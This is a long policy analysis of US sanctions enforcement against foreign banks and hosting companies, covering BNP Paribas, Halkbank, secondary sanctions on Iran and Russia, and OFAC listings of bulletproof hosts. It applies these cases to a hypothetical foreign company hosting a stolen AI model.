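Whether a payment through New York is unlawful depends on the sanctions program. Until November 2008, a "U-turn" exemption let US banks clear Iran-related payments between two banks that were neither American nor Iranian. The same kind of payment for a Sudanese client was illegal. No embargo covers stolen AI models, so the Indonesian company's $50,000 payment would normally be lawful unless OFAC put the host on its SDN List. If OFAC listed only the thief, the host would risk breaking the law by sending the thief a share of its revenue in dollars.

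### BNP Paribas

In 1997, shortly after the United States imposed its embargo on Sudan, BNP's Geneva subsidiary became the only European correspondent of a Sudanese state bank. Nearly all of Sudan's large banks came to hold dollar accounts there. By 2006 the Geneva office managed letters of credit (bank promises to pay a seller) for about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. BNP admitted these facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A* (2014).

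Banks in New York use software that searches payment messages for embargoed countries and listed names. BNP often evaded this screening by leaving the names out, and until 2004 it had a written policy of doing so for Sudanese clients. One employee asked for a payment "without mentioning Sudan to N.Y."

BNP Geneva also used "satellite banks", nine of them in third countries. A Sudanese bank moved dollars to a satellite bank's account inside BNP Geneva, a transfer that involved no American bank. The satellite bank then sent the same sum through New York in its own name, often a day or two later so that investigators could not match the transfers.

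New York regulators criticized BNP's controls in 2004. BNP executives responded by routing sanctioned clients' payments through an unaffiliated US bank instead of BNP's New York branch. In October 2004, a US law firm advised that sanctions covered these payments, but that BNP might escape a penalty if none of its US staff took part. Legal opinions in 2006 warned that BNP might be penalized anyway. In July 2006, BNP adopted a policy acknowledging that foreign banks had to take US sanctions into account in dollar payments, then moved about $6.4 billion for Sudanese clients over the next year.

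BNP's handling of Cuban payments was cruder. In February 2006, US banks blocked three payments because back-office staff had accidentally mentioned Cuban entities in them. BNP deleted the references, combined the payments into one sum and sent it through the unaffiliated US bank.

The authorities counted the money differently:

| Authority | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Payments that BNP willfully made for clients in Sudan ($6.4 billion), Cuba ($1.75 billion) and Iran ($0.69 billion) | $8.83 billion |
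| OFAC | 3,897 transfers between 2005 and 2012 involving Sudan, Iran, Cuba or Burma | $10.24 billion |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Dollar transactions for clients from Iran, Sudan and Cuba between 2002 and 2012 | More than $190 billion |

Export Law Blog objected that $160 billion of the New York total was Iranian business and that much of it was legal under the U-turn exemption. The state regulator's figure is therefore a poor measure of how much BNP moved illegally. The regulator's complaint about the missing names was reasonable, though, because a New York bank could not check whether a payment qualified for the exemption without knowing who was involved. The blog also argued that a state agency should not be enforcing US foreign policy.

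### The penalty

BNP pleaded guilty to New York State charges on June 30, 2014, and to a federal conspiracy charge on July 9. In May 2015 a federal judge ordered it to forfeit $8.8336 billion, fined it $140 million and put it on probation for five years. The US Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced* calls this the first conviction and sentencing of a financial institution for violating US sanctions.

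The forfeiture equaled the full value of the payments, not BNP's profit on them. Prosecutors and the bank agreed that the $140 million fine was twice BNP's gain from the offense, so BNP gained about $70 million and paid about 128 times that in total. Byrnes (2014), in *BNP Paribas Pays $8.9 Billion for Sanction Violations*, put the possible OFAC penalty alone at about $19 billion, but OFAC settled for $963 million, which BNP paid as part of the total.

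The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* reports that the New York regulator also required thirteen employees to leave, including the chief operating officer. The regulator barred BNP for one year from clearing dollars through its New York branch or other affiliates in the business lines at the center of the case. Those lines included the oil and gas finance business in Geneva, Paris and Singapore, according to Firstpost. The regulator imposed the suspension instead of revoking BNP's New York license, NZ Herald reports.

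The suspension was milder than it sounds because BNP arranged to clear the affected payments through another bank, so its oil clients could still use dollars, at some cost and inconvenience. Losing the license would have been much worse for a bank that financed trade around the world.

French officials protested during the talks. President François Hollande wrote to the Obama administration in April 2014 to ask for a "reasonable" solution, and his economy minister asked the Justice Department to be "fair and proportionate", WTOP reports. The French government warned that an excessive fine could affect negotiations on a transatlantic trade agreement. Christian Noyer, the governor of the Bank of France, went to New York to describe the risks to the French financial system, according to DW. President Obama declined to intervene.

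These efforts had little visible effect on the penalty. BNP had set aside $1.1 billion and paid about eight times that. According to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2014), the one important concession BNP won was a six-month delay before the clearing suspension began, which gave its clients time to make other arrangements. France's banking supervisor then joined the Federal Reserve (2014) in ordering BNP to comply with US sanctions worldwide.

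### Other banks

BNP's penalty was far larger than the others, but US authorities had been pursuing foreign banks for years. JD Supra reports that OFAC collected about $3.5 million from 108 cases in 2008, before higher penalties took effect, and more than $772 million from 27 cases in 2009. The average penalty rose from about $32,000 to nearly $29 million.

| Bank | Year | Amount | Main conduct |
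|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC (UK) | 2012 | $1.9 billion | Weak controls on Mexican drug money, and sanctions violations |
| Standard Chartered (UK) | 2012 | $667 million | Removing Iranian names from payments |
| BNP Paribas (France) | 2014 | $8.97 billion | Hiding Sudanese, Cuban and Iranian clients |
| Commerzbank (Germany) | 2015 | $1.45 billion | Hiding Iranian and Sudanese clients, and weak money-laundering controls |
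| An Italian bank | 2016 | $235 million | Opaque payments for Iranian clients, and weak money-laundering controls |

The HSBC figure, from IBTimes UK's *BNP Paribas Pays $9bn and Pleads Guilty to Violating US Sanctions*, mostly reflects money laundering, so it is a poor comparison for the sanctions cases. City AM's *BNP Paribas fined $8,973,600,000 for breaking US sanctions* gives Standard Chartered's payment as the previous record for breaching sanctions. Orrick's *NYDFS Fines Italian Bank $235 Million for Repeated Violations of BSA/AML Laws* (2016) covers the Italian case.

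All of these banks needed their New York operations, so they had strong reasons to settle. As a result, courts had few chances to test how far the theory of causing a violation extends.

### Halkbank

In 2019 US prosecutors charged Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, with fraud, money laundering and conspiracy for helping Iran evade sanctions, and the bank fought the case. Prosecutors alleged that it had secretly transferred $20 billion of restricted funds, converted oil revenue into gold and cash, and invented food shipments to justify the transfers. A jury had already convicted one of its executives, Mehmet Hakan Atilla, in 2018.

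The Straits Times' *Turkey's Halkbank, U.S. Justice Department agree to resolve criminal charges, judge says* traces the dispute over Halkbank's claim that, as a state-owned bank, it was immune from prosecution in another country's courts. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the US statute on foreign sovereign immunity did not protect the bank from criminal charges, but it told an appeals court to reconsider whether older common-law immunity did. The appeals court ruled that it did not, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court let that decision stand.

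The US government gave up its case against Halkbank after winning the argument over immunity. In March 2026, prosecutors announced a deferred prosecution agreement under which they would drop the charges if Halkbank stayed out of transactions that benefit Iran and let an outside firm review its compliance. The bank paid nothing and admitted no crime. A federal judge dismissed the indictment on June 17, 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey’s Halkbank* (2026).

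The prosecutors' reasons were mostly diplomatic. TRT World's *Türkiye's Halkbank and US agree on settlement, potentially ending years of litigation* reports that US Attorney Jay Clayton cited Turkey's help in freeing Israeli hostages and reaching the 2025 ceasefire in Gaza. OFAC closed its own review without further action. Turkish officials had earlier offered to settle for about $100 million.

Under the Halkbank rulings, state ownership would probably not protect a commercial data center from a US prosecution. A friendly government that owned one might still persuade Washington to drop the case, particularly if Washington needed its help with something else.

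### How banks changed

Manhattan District Attorney Cyrus Vance claimed that the seven large cases his office had resolved since 2009 had caused "a fundamental change in the way all banks conduct their business". Vance was praising his own work, but BNP's conduct supports part of the claim. The bank upgraded its filter to catch payments that might have had a name removed, and it ended all business with sanctioned entities in any currency. A euro payment with no connection to the United States would generally have been outside the law BNP had broken, so the bank went further than the dollar theory required.

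The improvement was uneven. The New York Department of Financial Services found in its *Consent Order* (2019) that Standard Chartered's efforts to comply with US sanctions after its 2012 settlement had been "far from adequate".

Other banks began to refuse lawful business. In January 2016, the United States and the European Union lifted many sanctions on Iran under the nuclear agreement, but Washington did not restore the U-turn exemption. European banks could again finance much trade with Iran as long as no payment passed through the United States, but most large ones declined to. Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London that May and assured them that legitimate business was allowed. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer and a former Treasury sanctions official, answered in the Wall Street Journal that HSBC did not intend to take on new business involving Iran.

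BNP's penalty makes Levey's position easy to understand. A bank might earn a few million dollars from Iranian trade, but one misrouted dollar payment could start an investigation of everything else it had done. Iranian banks' weak controls on money laundering were another reason to refuse, and it is hard to separate that reason from fear of penalties.

This caution may be the strongest pressure that dollar clearing puts on a host. The Malaysian host may have nothing in the United States to lose, but its bank has a correspondent account there. If US agencies publicly named the host as the operator of a stolen model, the bank might close the host's account before OFAC did anything, because one small customer is not worth an inquiry from New York. Without a public accusation, the bank's software would have no name to search for, and the host's receipts would look like those of any other technology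 company.

### Payments that stay outside the United States

The host can also keep its payments out of New York by asking its larger customers to open accounts at its own bank or by charging in Malaysian ringgit. BNP did something similar with its Cuban business. It took part in eight dollar credit facilities and had converted all but two to euros by May 2008. OFAC's Cuban charges covered only transfers to or through US institutions.

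Subscriptions are harder to insulate because customers who pay $20 a month will often want to use a card, and Visa and Mastercard are American companies. If the host accepted their cards, a US person could be involved even when the customer paid in ringgit. The host could insist on local bank transfers or cryptocurrency, but it would lose some customers.

A host of a stolen model could give up dollars much more easily than BNP's Sudanese clients could have. Those clients depended on foreign trade, and more than 90 percent of the letters of credit that BNP's Geneva office managed for them were in dollars. A host that sells the model's answers to people in Malaysia and Indonesia can pay for staff, rent and electricity in ringgit. It would need foreign currency mainly for new chips, which it buys only occasionally and could pay for through an intermediary. If its bank handled the ringgit payments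 entirely within Malaysia, US officials would have no US transaction to penalize and would have to threaten the bank with secondary sanctions instead.

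## Secondary sanctions on foreign banks, from Iran to Russia

The US Treasury can threaten to restrict a Malaysian bank's account in New York even if the bank handles a host's payments entirely in ringgit. Congress authorized such restrictions in a 2010 Iran sanctions law, and President Biden extended them in December 2023 to banks that deal with Russia's arms industry. In 2026 the Treasury penalized banks in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq over business with Iran.

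### How the account threat works

If the Treasury finds that a foreign bank has done prohibited business, it can bar US banks from opening or keeping a correspondent account for that bank. The ban also covers "payable-through accounts", which let a foreign bank's customers make payments directly from the bank's account at a US bank. The Treasury can instead let the account stay open under "strict conditions", such as a monthly cap on payments. According to National Law Review's *Treasury Expands Operation Economic Outcast Toolbox With Focus on Foreign Financial Institutions*, the Treasury publishes such conditions in the Federal Register. It puts banks that lose their accounts on the CAPTA List.

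A fine punishes a past violation and ends when the bank pays it. BNP Paribas, for example, paid its fine and kept its New York license. The Treasury can impose an account ban without showing that any payment touched the United States. No set payment ends the ban, which lasts until the Treasury lifts it, so its cost depends on how much dollar business the bank does.

Suppose a bank earns $3 million a year from Iranian clients and $60 million a year from customers who need dollar payments, and expects that a ban on its dollar payments would last five years. Keeping the Iranian clients would put $300 million at risk, so even a 1 percent annual chance of a ban would cancel the gain. A bank that earned $30 million a year from Iran and $1 million from dollar services would lose more by complying than by being banned.

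The Treasury can also go further and put the bank on the SDN List.

### Kunlun and Elaf

The 2010 law is the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act, or CISADA. Under Section 104(c), foreign banks can lose their US accounts if they knowingly handle significant transactions for Iranian banks on the US sanctions list, among other conduct. Congress defined "knowingly" to include cases where a bank should have known, so a bank cannot protect itself by failing to ask.

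The Treasury first used section 104(c) on July 31, 2012, against Bank of Kunlun in China and Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Obama Administration Announces New U.S. Sanctions Targeting Iran*. US banks had ten days to close any accounts they held for either one. They did not have to freeze the two banks' assets or reject payments that involved them, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Expands US Extraterritorial Sanctions on Iran's Petroleum Sales*, although regulators expected extra checks. Kunlun's payments could therefore still reach New York through another bank willing to take the risk.

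Elaf, a private bank, had served the Export Development Bank of Iran, which the United States and the European Union had sanctioned. A New York Times investigation, summarized in CNAS's *U.S. Officials Put Pressure on Iraqi Bank with Illicit Ties to Iran* (2012), described Elaf as part of a network of banks and oil smugglers that supplied Iran with dollars. Elaf contacted the Treasury at once. Arab News' *US removes Iraqi bank from Iran sanctions list* (2013) reports that it froze the Iranian bank's assets and cut its exposure to Iran's financial system. The Treasury lifted the ban on May 17, 2013, less than ten months after imposing it.

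Kunlun, a subsidiary of the state oil company CNPC, kept its Iranian clients and became the main channel for Chinese payments to Iran, helped by its small dollar business and Beijing's support. It stopped taking Iranian payments for a time in late 2018, when US oil sanctions returned, then resumed on narrower terms. *OFAC Iran FAQ 207*, an annotated copy of Treasury guidance, notes that the ban was still in force in December 2020. By then, only Kunlun and Elaf had received this penalty. The Maritime Executive's *US Treasury Says Sanctions on Iran's Bankers Are Coming Soon* reports that Kunlun was still under sanctions in 2026.

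The two banks differed in their political circumstances as well as their choices. Elaf's home government kept its oil revenue at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and so had strong reason to avoid a dispute with the United States, while Kunlun's parent belonged to a government that rejected US sanctions outright. The reason for the Treasury's restraint after 2012 is also unclear. The threat may have deterred other banks so effectively that the Treasury had no cause to act, or the Treasury may have been unwilling to punish the banks that ignored it.

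### Iran's oil sales

Iran's foreign buyers paid for its oil through its central bank. In December 2011 Congress threatened the US accounts of banks that handled those payments. According to White & Case, banks qualified for an exception if the State Department found that their country had significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian crude, even if it had not ended them. The White House claimed in July 2012 that every major purchaser had made such cuts and received an exception.

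The US Energy Information Administration put Iran's exports of crude and condensate (a light oil) at about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 and a little over 1 million in 2013. The threat of sanctions on foreign banks was not the only cause of the fall in exports. SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks in March 2012, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil that July. But EU countries had been buying only about 600,000 barrels a day, less than half of the fall. Asian buyers accounted for most of the rest, though their governments had imposed no embargo, which is fairly good evidence that the threat worked.

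From February 2013, US law also exposed banks to sanctions if they let Iran take its oil money home. The money had to stay in the buying country, where Iran could spend it on that country's goods or on food and medicine. Prosecutors accused Halkbank of releasing this kind of restricted money. In July 2015, as Congress considered the nuclear agreement, Treasury Secretary Jack Lew estimated that Iran had over $100 billion abroad and would be able to use only about half of it.

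The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its oil sanctions that November. The European Union revived a law forbidding its firms to comply, but the large companies left Iran anyway. By 2020 Iran was exporting well under 500,000 barrels a day by most estimates, compared with about 2.5 million in early 2018.

This time the oil trade recovered while the sanctions were still in force. Tanker-tracking firms estimated exports at around 1.5 million barrels a day in 2024, almost all to China. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had been buying more than 90 percent of Iran's oil. *Treasury directs banks to steer clear of China's 'teapot' refineries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that independent Chinese refineries known as "teapots" played a key part in this trade. Iran used front companies to broker shipments and accept payments. The threat cut sales quickly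 in both periods, but after 2018 Iran found buyers who did not need dollars.

### Executive Order 14114

On December 22, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which added a section on foreign banks to Executive Order 14024, the main Russia sanctions order of 2021. According to the White House's *Biden Administration Expands U.S. Sanctions Authorities to Target Financial Facilitators* (2023), the order was meant to warn foreign banks that they could lose access to the US financial system if they helped Russia's military industry. Biden relied on his emergency powers under IEEPA rather than a new law from Congress, and a later president could threaten the banks of AI hosts in the same way after declaring an emergency over stolen models.

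Two kinds of business put a bank at risk. One is a significant transaction for anyone the United States had sanctioned for operating in Russia's technology, defense, construction, aerospace or manufacturing sectors, as listed by JD Supra. The other is business that involves "Russia's military-industrial base", whoever the customer is. The order's text, published by the White House (2023), covers any significant transaction of that second kind and also "any service", with no minimum size. Business of this kind includes the direct or indirect supply of goods that the Treasury specifies. OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 11(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14024* (2023), issued the same day, lists those goods, including certain machine tools, bearings, electronic test equipment and materials for making semiconductors.

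CISADA applies only to a bank that knew or should have known what it was doing. The 2023 order has no such condition, and Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) notes that the order can reach a bank that acted "knowingly or unknowingly". A Turkish bank that financed bearings labeled as kitchen parts could therefore lose its US account even if the exporter had deceived it. Knowledge still matters in practice, because OFAC considers management's awareness, among other factors, when deciding whether a transaction is significant.

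The Treasury may close or restrict a foreign bank's US accounts or freeze all the bank's property in the United States, but it isn't required to do either. Protiviti's *Ten Things Foreign Financial Institutions Should Know About Executive Order 14114* explains that losing the accounts is enough to shut a bank out of the dollar market.

On June 12, 2024, OFAC expanded its definition of Russia's military-industrial base to include every person and company whose assets the United States had frozen under Executive Order 14024. Press reports at the time said the number covered rose from roughly 1,200 to more than 4,500. The additions included Sberbank and VTB, Russia's two largest banks. Before the change, an Istanbul bank receiving a furniture payment from Sberbank had to worry about who was buying the furniture and whether it was on the list of covered goods. Afterwards, Sberbank's involvement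 was enough to put the Istanbul bank at risk of secondary sanctions. Foreign banks could still handle transactions that OFAC licensed for US persons, including those for food, medicine and, at that time, energy.

### Trade and payments with Russia

Banks in China, Turkey and the Emirates began delaying, returning and refusing Russian payments early in 2024, before OFAC had penalized any bank under the order. The effect on trade was sharp but uneven.

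| Exports to Russia | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From China | About $111 billion | About $115 billion | Up about 4% |
| From Turkey | About $10.9 billion | About $8.6 billion | Down about 21% |

China's exports to Russia grew by nearly half in 2023. In March 2024 they were about 16 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data, but they recovered, and the 2024 total was slightly higher than 2023's. They fell by about a tenth in 2025. That decline is weak evidence of sanctions pressure, because Russian demand for Chinese cars also collapsed under high interest rates and new fees. Turkey's exports to Russia did not recover in 2024. The threat of sanctions on banks probably explains much of that, although the United States was also pressing Turkey to stop shipments of US-made electronics.

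Payments recovered once they were routed through intermediaries. A Russian importer gives rubles to a payment agent that controls a trading company in a third country, often the Emirates. That company pays the Chinese supplier from its own account, so the supplier's bank sees an ordinary payment from a Dubai firm. BNP's satellite banks had hidden Sudanese clients in much the same way.

The largest documented example is A7, a Russian-linked network that also served Iran. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) counted more than $17 billion in transactions by A7's agent companies between January 2025 and June 2026, or just under $1 billion a month. FinCEN proposes to restrict six agents, all in the Emirates, according to National Law Review. The Treasury accuses the network of using falsified trade documents and misleading descriptions of goods. The $17 billion covers more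 than Russia's trade with the Emirates, so it does not measure how much of that trade recovered. But it suggests that the Emirates remained useful for hiding payments after their banks had become more careful.

### Listings and threats in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 OFAC froze the US assets of Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan for helping a sanctioned Russian bank evade sanctions. The European Union acted against Chinese banks over Russia before Washington did. In July 2025 it barred dealings with two small banks near the Russian border, and China responded the next month with measures against two Lithuanian banks.

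The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, shifted US pressure back to the banks that serve Iran. In April Bessent said the Treasury had written to two Chinese banks, threatening secondary sanctions if it could prove that Iranian money was flowing through their accounts. TRT World's *China decries US sanctions threat on its banks over Iran* reports that China's foreign ministry called such sanctions illegal because the UN Security Council had not authorized them. On April 28 the Treasury urged banks to look more closely at any business that might involve the teapot refineries, five of which it had already sanctioned.

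On August 24 the Treasury launched a wider campaign, Operation Economic Outcast. Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting "Operation Economic Outcast" To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026) reports that OFAC extended the threat of secondary sanctions to people operating in Iran's aviation, digital asset, gold, shipping and technology sectors. Bessent promised countries a "cure period" to end their business with Iran. Asked why he did not punish everyone immediately, he answered, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?"

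The Treasury used three different penalties against banks:

- **Asset freezes.** On September 4 OFAC listed Golden Global, a Turkish investment bank, and two of its subsidiaries. According to an Associated Press report, Los Angeles Times' *U.S. issues sanctions on Turkish bank* (2026), the Treasury accused the bank of moving Iran's oil revenue from China to Turkey and converting it into cash and gold. OFAC gave the bank's customers until September 19 to wind down their dealings.
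- **A money-laundering measure.** On August 28 FinCEN proposed to bar US banks from keeping correspondent accounts for the Emirates operations of Banque Misr, a large Egyptian bank. It relied on section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which does not require OFAC to list the bank.
- **A second listing.** On September 14 OFAC listed VTB, already under Russia sanctions, for helping Iran evade sanctions. Foreign banks that deal with VTB now face risks under both programs. VTB's branch in Shanghai had been one of the routes for payments between Russia and China.

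Anews' *US says foreign financial institutions doing business with Iran may be sanctioned* (2026) reports that OFAC told foreign banks on October 5 that it could target them "at any time without advance notification". Ten days later OFAC listed an Iraqi bank, International Development Bank for Investment and Finance, and the State Department listed a Cuban bank, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Targets Iranian Financial And Charity Networks Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). In November OFAC turned to oil brokers, exchange houses and front companies, according to the same firm's *Operation Economic Outcast Expands Focus On Iran’s Oil And Shadow Banking Networks* (2026).

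No Chinese bank appears in National Law Review's list of the campaign's financial targets up to early October, although the Treasury had evidence that money was moving through China. FinCEN identified about $14.7 billion in transactions potentially linked to Iran's shadow banks between January 2025 and August 2026. JNS's *US government sanctions more than two dozen people, entities* reports that the largest route, worth $2.6 billion, ran through banks in China to the Emirates. The Chinese banks received letters, while Golden Global, a smaller bank that handled tens of millions of dollars for Iran's Revolutionary Guard by the Treasury's account, lost its access to dollars.

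Jim Mullinax, a former State Department sanctions official, expected China to retaliate and thought its response would depend on the size of the bank. Bessent also had to prepare for a summit with China. He planned to discuss Iran's finances with Vice Premier He Lifeng beforehand, according to The National's *Bessent to hold talks with China on Iran financial ties* (2026).

### Which banks complied

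Banks' dependence on dollars explains their responses to secondary sanctions better than the Treasury's willingness to punish. Large Chinese banks limited Russian payments in 2024 because they had enormous dollar businesses to lose, even though American officials were unlikely to cut off banks of that size. Small regional banks, which had far less to lose, continued to take some of the payments that the large banks refused.

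Elaf also knew which client had caused the problem and could freeze that client's assets, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions within a year. A bank has less certainty under the Russia order, because the Treasury can penalize it over a shipment whose paperwork was false. The easiest protection is to refuse all Russian business, including lawful sales of ordinary goods. This makes the threat stronger but also cuts off trade that Washington did not intend to stop.

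Support from the bank's own government mattered as well. The Emirates' central bank announced an urgent examination of Banque Misr's local branches two days after FinCEN's proposal. But the Emirates had already suspended trade and financial transactions with Iran before the American campaign began, citing the threat Iran posed to the region. China's government publicly rejected the US demands, and Kunlun's ban has now lasted fourteen years without a settlement, whereas Elaf reached one in ten months.

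Banks can comply fully and still process a host's payments. If the Malaysian bank closed the account of a host that US officials had named, the host could collect its fees through a trading company with a different name and bank. That bank would have no reason to refuse the company until investigators connected it to the host.

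## Sanctions on hosting and cloud companies

OFAC can identify a host to every bank at once by adding it to the SDN List. In 2025 it listed four foreign companies for renting servers or internet addresses to criminals. OFAC did not accuse any of them of hosting a stolen AI model, but the same legal grounds would apply to a company that did.

### Grounds for listing a company that rents out servers

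OFAC acted under Executive Order 13694, the cyber sanctions order that President Obama issued in April 2015 when he declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. His successors have renewed the emergency every year and amended the order several times. OFAC could therefore list the host of a hacked model without a new emergency declaration.

The order's "material support" clause is the easiest to apply to a host. It covers anyone who has "materially assisted, sponsored, or provided financial, material, or technological support" for a harmful cyber operation, and anyone who supplied goods or services for it, which includes renting out a server. The clause applies even if the supplier did not know what the customer was doing. A host that keeps an already listed hacker as a customer also risks sanctions, even if the hacker now uses the servers only for email.

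OFAC relied on this clause to sanction Funnull, a company based in the Philippines, as the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* explains. It went further with Aeza Group, a Russian host, finding it "responsible or complicit" in the attacks themselves, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. Both companies faced the same consequences.

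The order also covers people who receive or use stolen trade secrets for commercial advantage, according to the National Law Review. This ground does require knowledge of the theft. A Malaysian host that ran a stolen model and sold the answers would be using the trade secret. If it only rented servers to the thief, the thief would be using the trade secret and the host would be supporting that use.

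The clause of the order that OFAC applied to Funnull and Aeza covers operations that misappropriate money, intellectual property or confidential data "for commercial or competitive advantage or private financial gain". It might not cover military hackers who stole a model purely for weapons research, but a host that sold access to the same model would supply the commercial motive.

OFAC can list a company without first proving its case in court. It needs a reasonable basis and may rely on classified evidence. The company can then ask to be removed or sue, but US judges give OFAC wide latitude in these suits.

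The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 separately requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens US security or the economy. It applies however the secrets were stolen, so it would cover theft by an employee who walked out with the weights on a drive, while the cyber order's clause on stolen secrets covers only theft by computer.

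The State Department first used the act in the Operation Zero case. It listed the broker's Emirati affiliate, Special Technology Services, which the government said had helped the broker evade sanctions. State did not have to accuse the affiliate of stealing anything itself. But the affiliate belonged to the broker's network, so the case is a weaker precedent for listing an independent host that took on a thief as one customer among hundreds.

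### What happened to the listed hosts

Most of the hosting and cloud companies OFAC has listed are "bulletproof" hosts, which advertise that they will ignore complaints and police requests. In February 2025, a State Department spokesperson said Russia still gave cybercriminals a safe harbor (Bruce, 2025, *Sanctioning Key Infrastructure Enabling Russia-Based Ransomware Attacks*). This helps explain why the United States turned to sanctions.

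| Company | Listed | Countries | Allegation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zservers (Russia) | February 2025 | US, UK, Australia | Leased internet addresses to the LockBit ransomware group | Dutch police seized 127 servers the next day |
| Funnull (Philippines) | May 2025 | US | Sold internet addresses to investment scammers | The criminal network it served went on under new front companies |
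| Aeza Group (Russia) | July 2025 | US, then UK | Hosted ransomware and password-stealing software | Moved its internet addresses to new companies |
| Media Land (Russia) | November 2025 | US, UK, Australia | Hosted LockBit and other ransomware groups | Unclear |

Zservers lost the most equipment, which Dutch police seized. Willkie's *United States, United Kingdom and Australia impose joint sanctions* (2025) dates the listing to February 11. Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers* reports that officers raided an Amsterdam data center on February 12, after investigating for more than a year, and found hacking tools belonging to the LockBit and Conti ransomware groups. Because the investigation began long before OFAC imposed the sanctions, the shutdown cannot be credited to them.

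Aeza's response is the best documented. Internet traffic reaches servers through numerical addresses, which hosts hold in blocks recorded by a regional registry. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* reports that a Serbian company called Smart Digital Ideas was registered within hours of the listing, and that Aeza began moving its American addresses there within a day. It also reports that a British company called Hypercore appeared on July 3 with links to Aeza's equipment, and that one block of addresses passed to Hypercore the next day.

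OFAC listed Hypercore, Smart Digital Ideas and a third front company, in Uzbekistan, on November 19, more than four months after it sanctioned Aeza. The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* reports that the United Kingdom also sanctioned Hypercore. OFAC had already listed the three men who each owned a third of Aeza, but its 50 percent ownership rule does not cover a front company registered in someone else's name until investigators connect it to the group.

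Aeza also needed a larger network to carry its traffic. The British provider DataCamp dropped Aeza in 2024, a year before any sanctions, after researchers linked it to Russian disinformation. Aeza replaced DataCamp with the German carrier aurologic, which was still carrying about half of Aeza's British address blocks at the time of Recorded Future's report. Aurologic's chief executive told critics that Aeza Group was not a contractual customer and that his company followed German law. OFAC could in principle list a carrier that keeps a blocked company online, but cutting off a German firm with many lawful customers would be a much larger step than listing a bulletproof host.

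Publicity might have hurt Aeza about as much as the sanctions listing did. The Russian security service had raided its headquarters and arrested two of its founders that April over a drug marketplace. Aeza stayed in business after both the arrests and the sanctions.

There is less information about Media Land, so it is harder to judge whether the sanctions worked. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* describes almost a decade of service to ransomware groups. OFAC listed the company's director, its finance manager, an employee who dealt with criminal customers and several sister companies. Naming so many people at once makes it less useful to quickly rename the company.

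In May 2025, the European Union sanctioned the owners of Stark Industries, a hosting company it linked to Russian cyberattacks. By September, the company had changed its name and transferred its assets to related firms, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025).

European police had better results against First VPN, a service that hid the origin of ransomware attacks. Mondaq's *OFAC Targets Cybercrime Enablers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* reports that they took down its website and servers in May 2026 with help from the FBI, and that OFAC listed the company and its administrator only in July. In both cases where servers are known to have gone offline, they were in countries whose police were willing to seize them.

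An AI host has more to lose than Aeza did, because advanced chips are expensive and hard to replace. But its owners could copy the cheaper part of Aeza's method by forming a new Malaysian company, leasing it the building and servers, and reopening under another name without moving any equipment. Such a lease might need a BIS license, but the owners could carry it out without the cooperation of anyone in the United States.

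### American suppliers

Sanctions on a host take effect partly through its American suppliers. A US cloud company must stop serving a listed customer, freeze any of the customer's property it holds, and report the frozen property to OFAC. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC about $3 million, largely because it had sold software and services through resellers without learning who the final customers were.

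The Funnull case shows how much a host can depend on such suppliers and how slowly they may react. The company bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud providers around the world and resold them to scammers, so fraudulent websites appeared to be hosted on reputable networks. The Treasury linked Funnull to most of the virtual currency investment scam sites reported to the FBI and to more than $200 million in losses by American victims.

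More than a month after the listing, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) found that Funnull's administrator, Liu Lizhi, still had accounts at Facebook, GitHub, PayPal and Twitter/X. The security company Silent Push had identified the accounts by tracing Liu's online personas. Its *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* reported that some companies did not ban the accounts immediately or take any significant action. Missing these accounts matters less than missing a contract for rented servers, but Liu was using a name on the sanctions list, which made him easier to find than a customer with false papers.

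By 2026 the wider scam network that used Funnull had adapted. Silent Push (2026) describes new front companies with clean records and websites that block visitors from the United States, which makes the sites harder for American investigators to see. Infosecurity Magazine's *Triad Nexus Expands Global Fraud Operations Despite US Sanctions* reports that the network also turned toward emerging markets. Silent Push sells tools for detecting such networks, so it has an interest in describing them as persistent, but its account agrees with what Recorded Future, a competitor, saw at Aeza.

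OFAC alleges that First VPN's administrator used two false identities to rent infrastructure from companies that might have refused him under his real name.

A company hosting a stolen model on its own chips in its own building would depend less on American suppliers than Funnull did. If sanctioned, it would probably lose access to Apple's and Google's app stores, card payments, and technical support for its American equipment, but the Jakarta customer could still reach the model through an ordinary website. A host that rented its chips from a US cloud company would be much more vulnerable, because that one supplier could shut down the whole service.

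### The exemption for information

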